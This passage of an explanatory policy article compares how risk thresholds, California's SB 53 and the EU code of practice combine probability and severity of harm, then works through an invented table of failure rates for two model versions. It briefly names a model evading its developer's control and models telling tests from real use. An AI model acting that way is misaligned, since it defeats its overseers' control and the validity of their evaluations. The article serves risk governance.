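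According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), companies did not seem to use explicit limits on risk, and instead decided which models were too risky to release based on what the models could do. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, since a few hundred tasks may show whether a model can find serious security flaws. But a capability threshold doesn't give the probability that anyone will be harmed.

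*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The framework ruled out some risks of "severe harm" without defining the phrase, and its threshold for cyberattacks included additional expected harm "at severe scale" without giving an amount. The paper recommended that the company state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity, with severity measured in terms such as economic damage or lives lost.

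### How two existing rules combine probability and severity

California's SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, puts a number on severity but not on probability. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

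- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the single-incident rule, ordinary failures do not add up to a catastrophe, whatever their total cost. Over 10 billion tasks, A's serious failures cost about $1 billion and its minor ones cost another $1 billion, but no single failure comes close to the threshold. A single catastrophe from B costs ten times the threshold, but it might not count either. If B wiped out a company's records by mistake while following instructions, the incident would probably not fit any of the three descriptions. An assessor who used the legal definition as a complete list of severe failures could therefore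 miss a large part of expected harm.

The law also sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so a reader can't tell whether A's 1% chance over 10 billion tasks would qualify. Large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a framework with thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. When they deploy a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The law doesn't require them to include the corresponding results for the previous version.

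The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits developers who sign it to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The estimate can be a range of percentages combined with a range of costs in euros, or a single word such as "moderate", so two developers could both comply with estimates that nobody can compare.

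To decide whether a risk is acceptable, developers must set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must define these tiers by capability and may add risk estimates. They also need a safety margin that allows for uncertain tests, later gains in capability and people getting around safeguards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this step as comparing estimates of probability and severity with tiers set in advance. This fairly summarises the intention, but a tier based only on capability can be compared with such estimates only indirectly.

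The code requires a developer's report to the EU's AI Office to describe how a model differs from the developer's other models, how people are expected to use it, and how test scores compare across versions. The report must also state the conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Developers must update it if the model gets new tools or its use changes materially. These requirements cover much of the information about exposure needed to compare versions.

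A new model can skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted earlier one. To qualify, it must not introduce a materially different way of causing the harm or score more than slightly higher on the relevant capability tests, and the developer must know of no other reason to think the risk has materially increased. Even with a lower failure rate, Version B would probably not qualify if its new access created a new route to catastrophe. The rule is sensible for a successor that is both more reliable and more capable, but it works only if the developer foresees the new route.

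### What a report on a new version could contain

A useful report would give the rate, severity and exposure for each class of failure, in both the new version and its predecessor. This invented example assumes 10 billion tasks of expected use and a million representative tests of each version.

| Kind of failure and severity | Version | Tasks that could cause it | Failures in tests | 95% upper limit on rate, per million tasks | Upper limit on expected harm per task |
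|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, $100 | A | 10 billion | 1,000 | 1,054 | $0.11 |
| | B | 10 billion | 100 | 118 | $0.01 |
| Serious, $100,000 | A | 1 billion | 1 | 4.7 | $0.47 |
| | B | 2 billion | 0 | 3.0 | $0.30 |
| Catastrophic, $10 billion | A | 2 million | 0 | 3.0 | $30,000 |
| | B | 100 million | 0 | 3.0 | $30,000 |

The average harm in these tests would be $0.20 per task for A and $0.01 for B. The table shows that this improvement comes entirely from minor and serious failures, and that the test results can't be used to distinguish the versions on catastrophes. It also shows that fifty times as many tasks could cause a catastrophe with B as with A. A developer can count those tasks from permissions and usage records without waiting for a catastrophe, so a rise in exposure may be the earliest warning available.

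The figures are comparable only if the developer runs the same tests on both versions with the same judge, preferably at the same time. The report should also say how many of the tests were independent, what share of failures the judge detects, and whether either version could distinguish the tests from real use. It should give ranges for the severities too. If a catastrophe could cost anything from $1 billion to $100 billion, the limit on expected harm runs from $3,000 to $300,000 per task. The developer can give its best estimate beside each limit and explain which parts come from data and which from judgement.

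Knowing the exposure also shows where more testing would help. Suppose the developer runs another million tests of each version, all on tasks that could cause a catastrophe, and again finds none. The upper limit is then three catastrophes per million such tasks. These tasks make up one in 5,000 of A's tasks and one in 100 of B's, so the limit on expected harm falls to $6 per task for A and $300 for B. The limit is now higher for B, as the true expected harm is. But both limits are still about 600 times the true figures, and over 10 billion tasks they would allow six catastrophes from A and 300 from B. They also depend on the developer having found every kind of task that could cause a catastrophe, and on test systems being realistic enough for the model to fail as it would on real systems.
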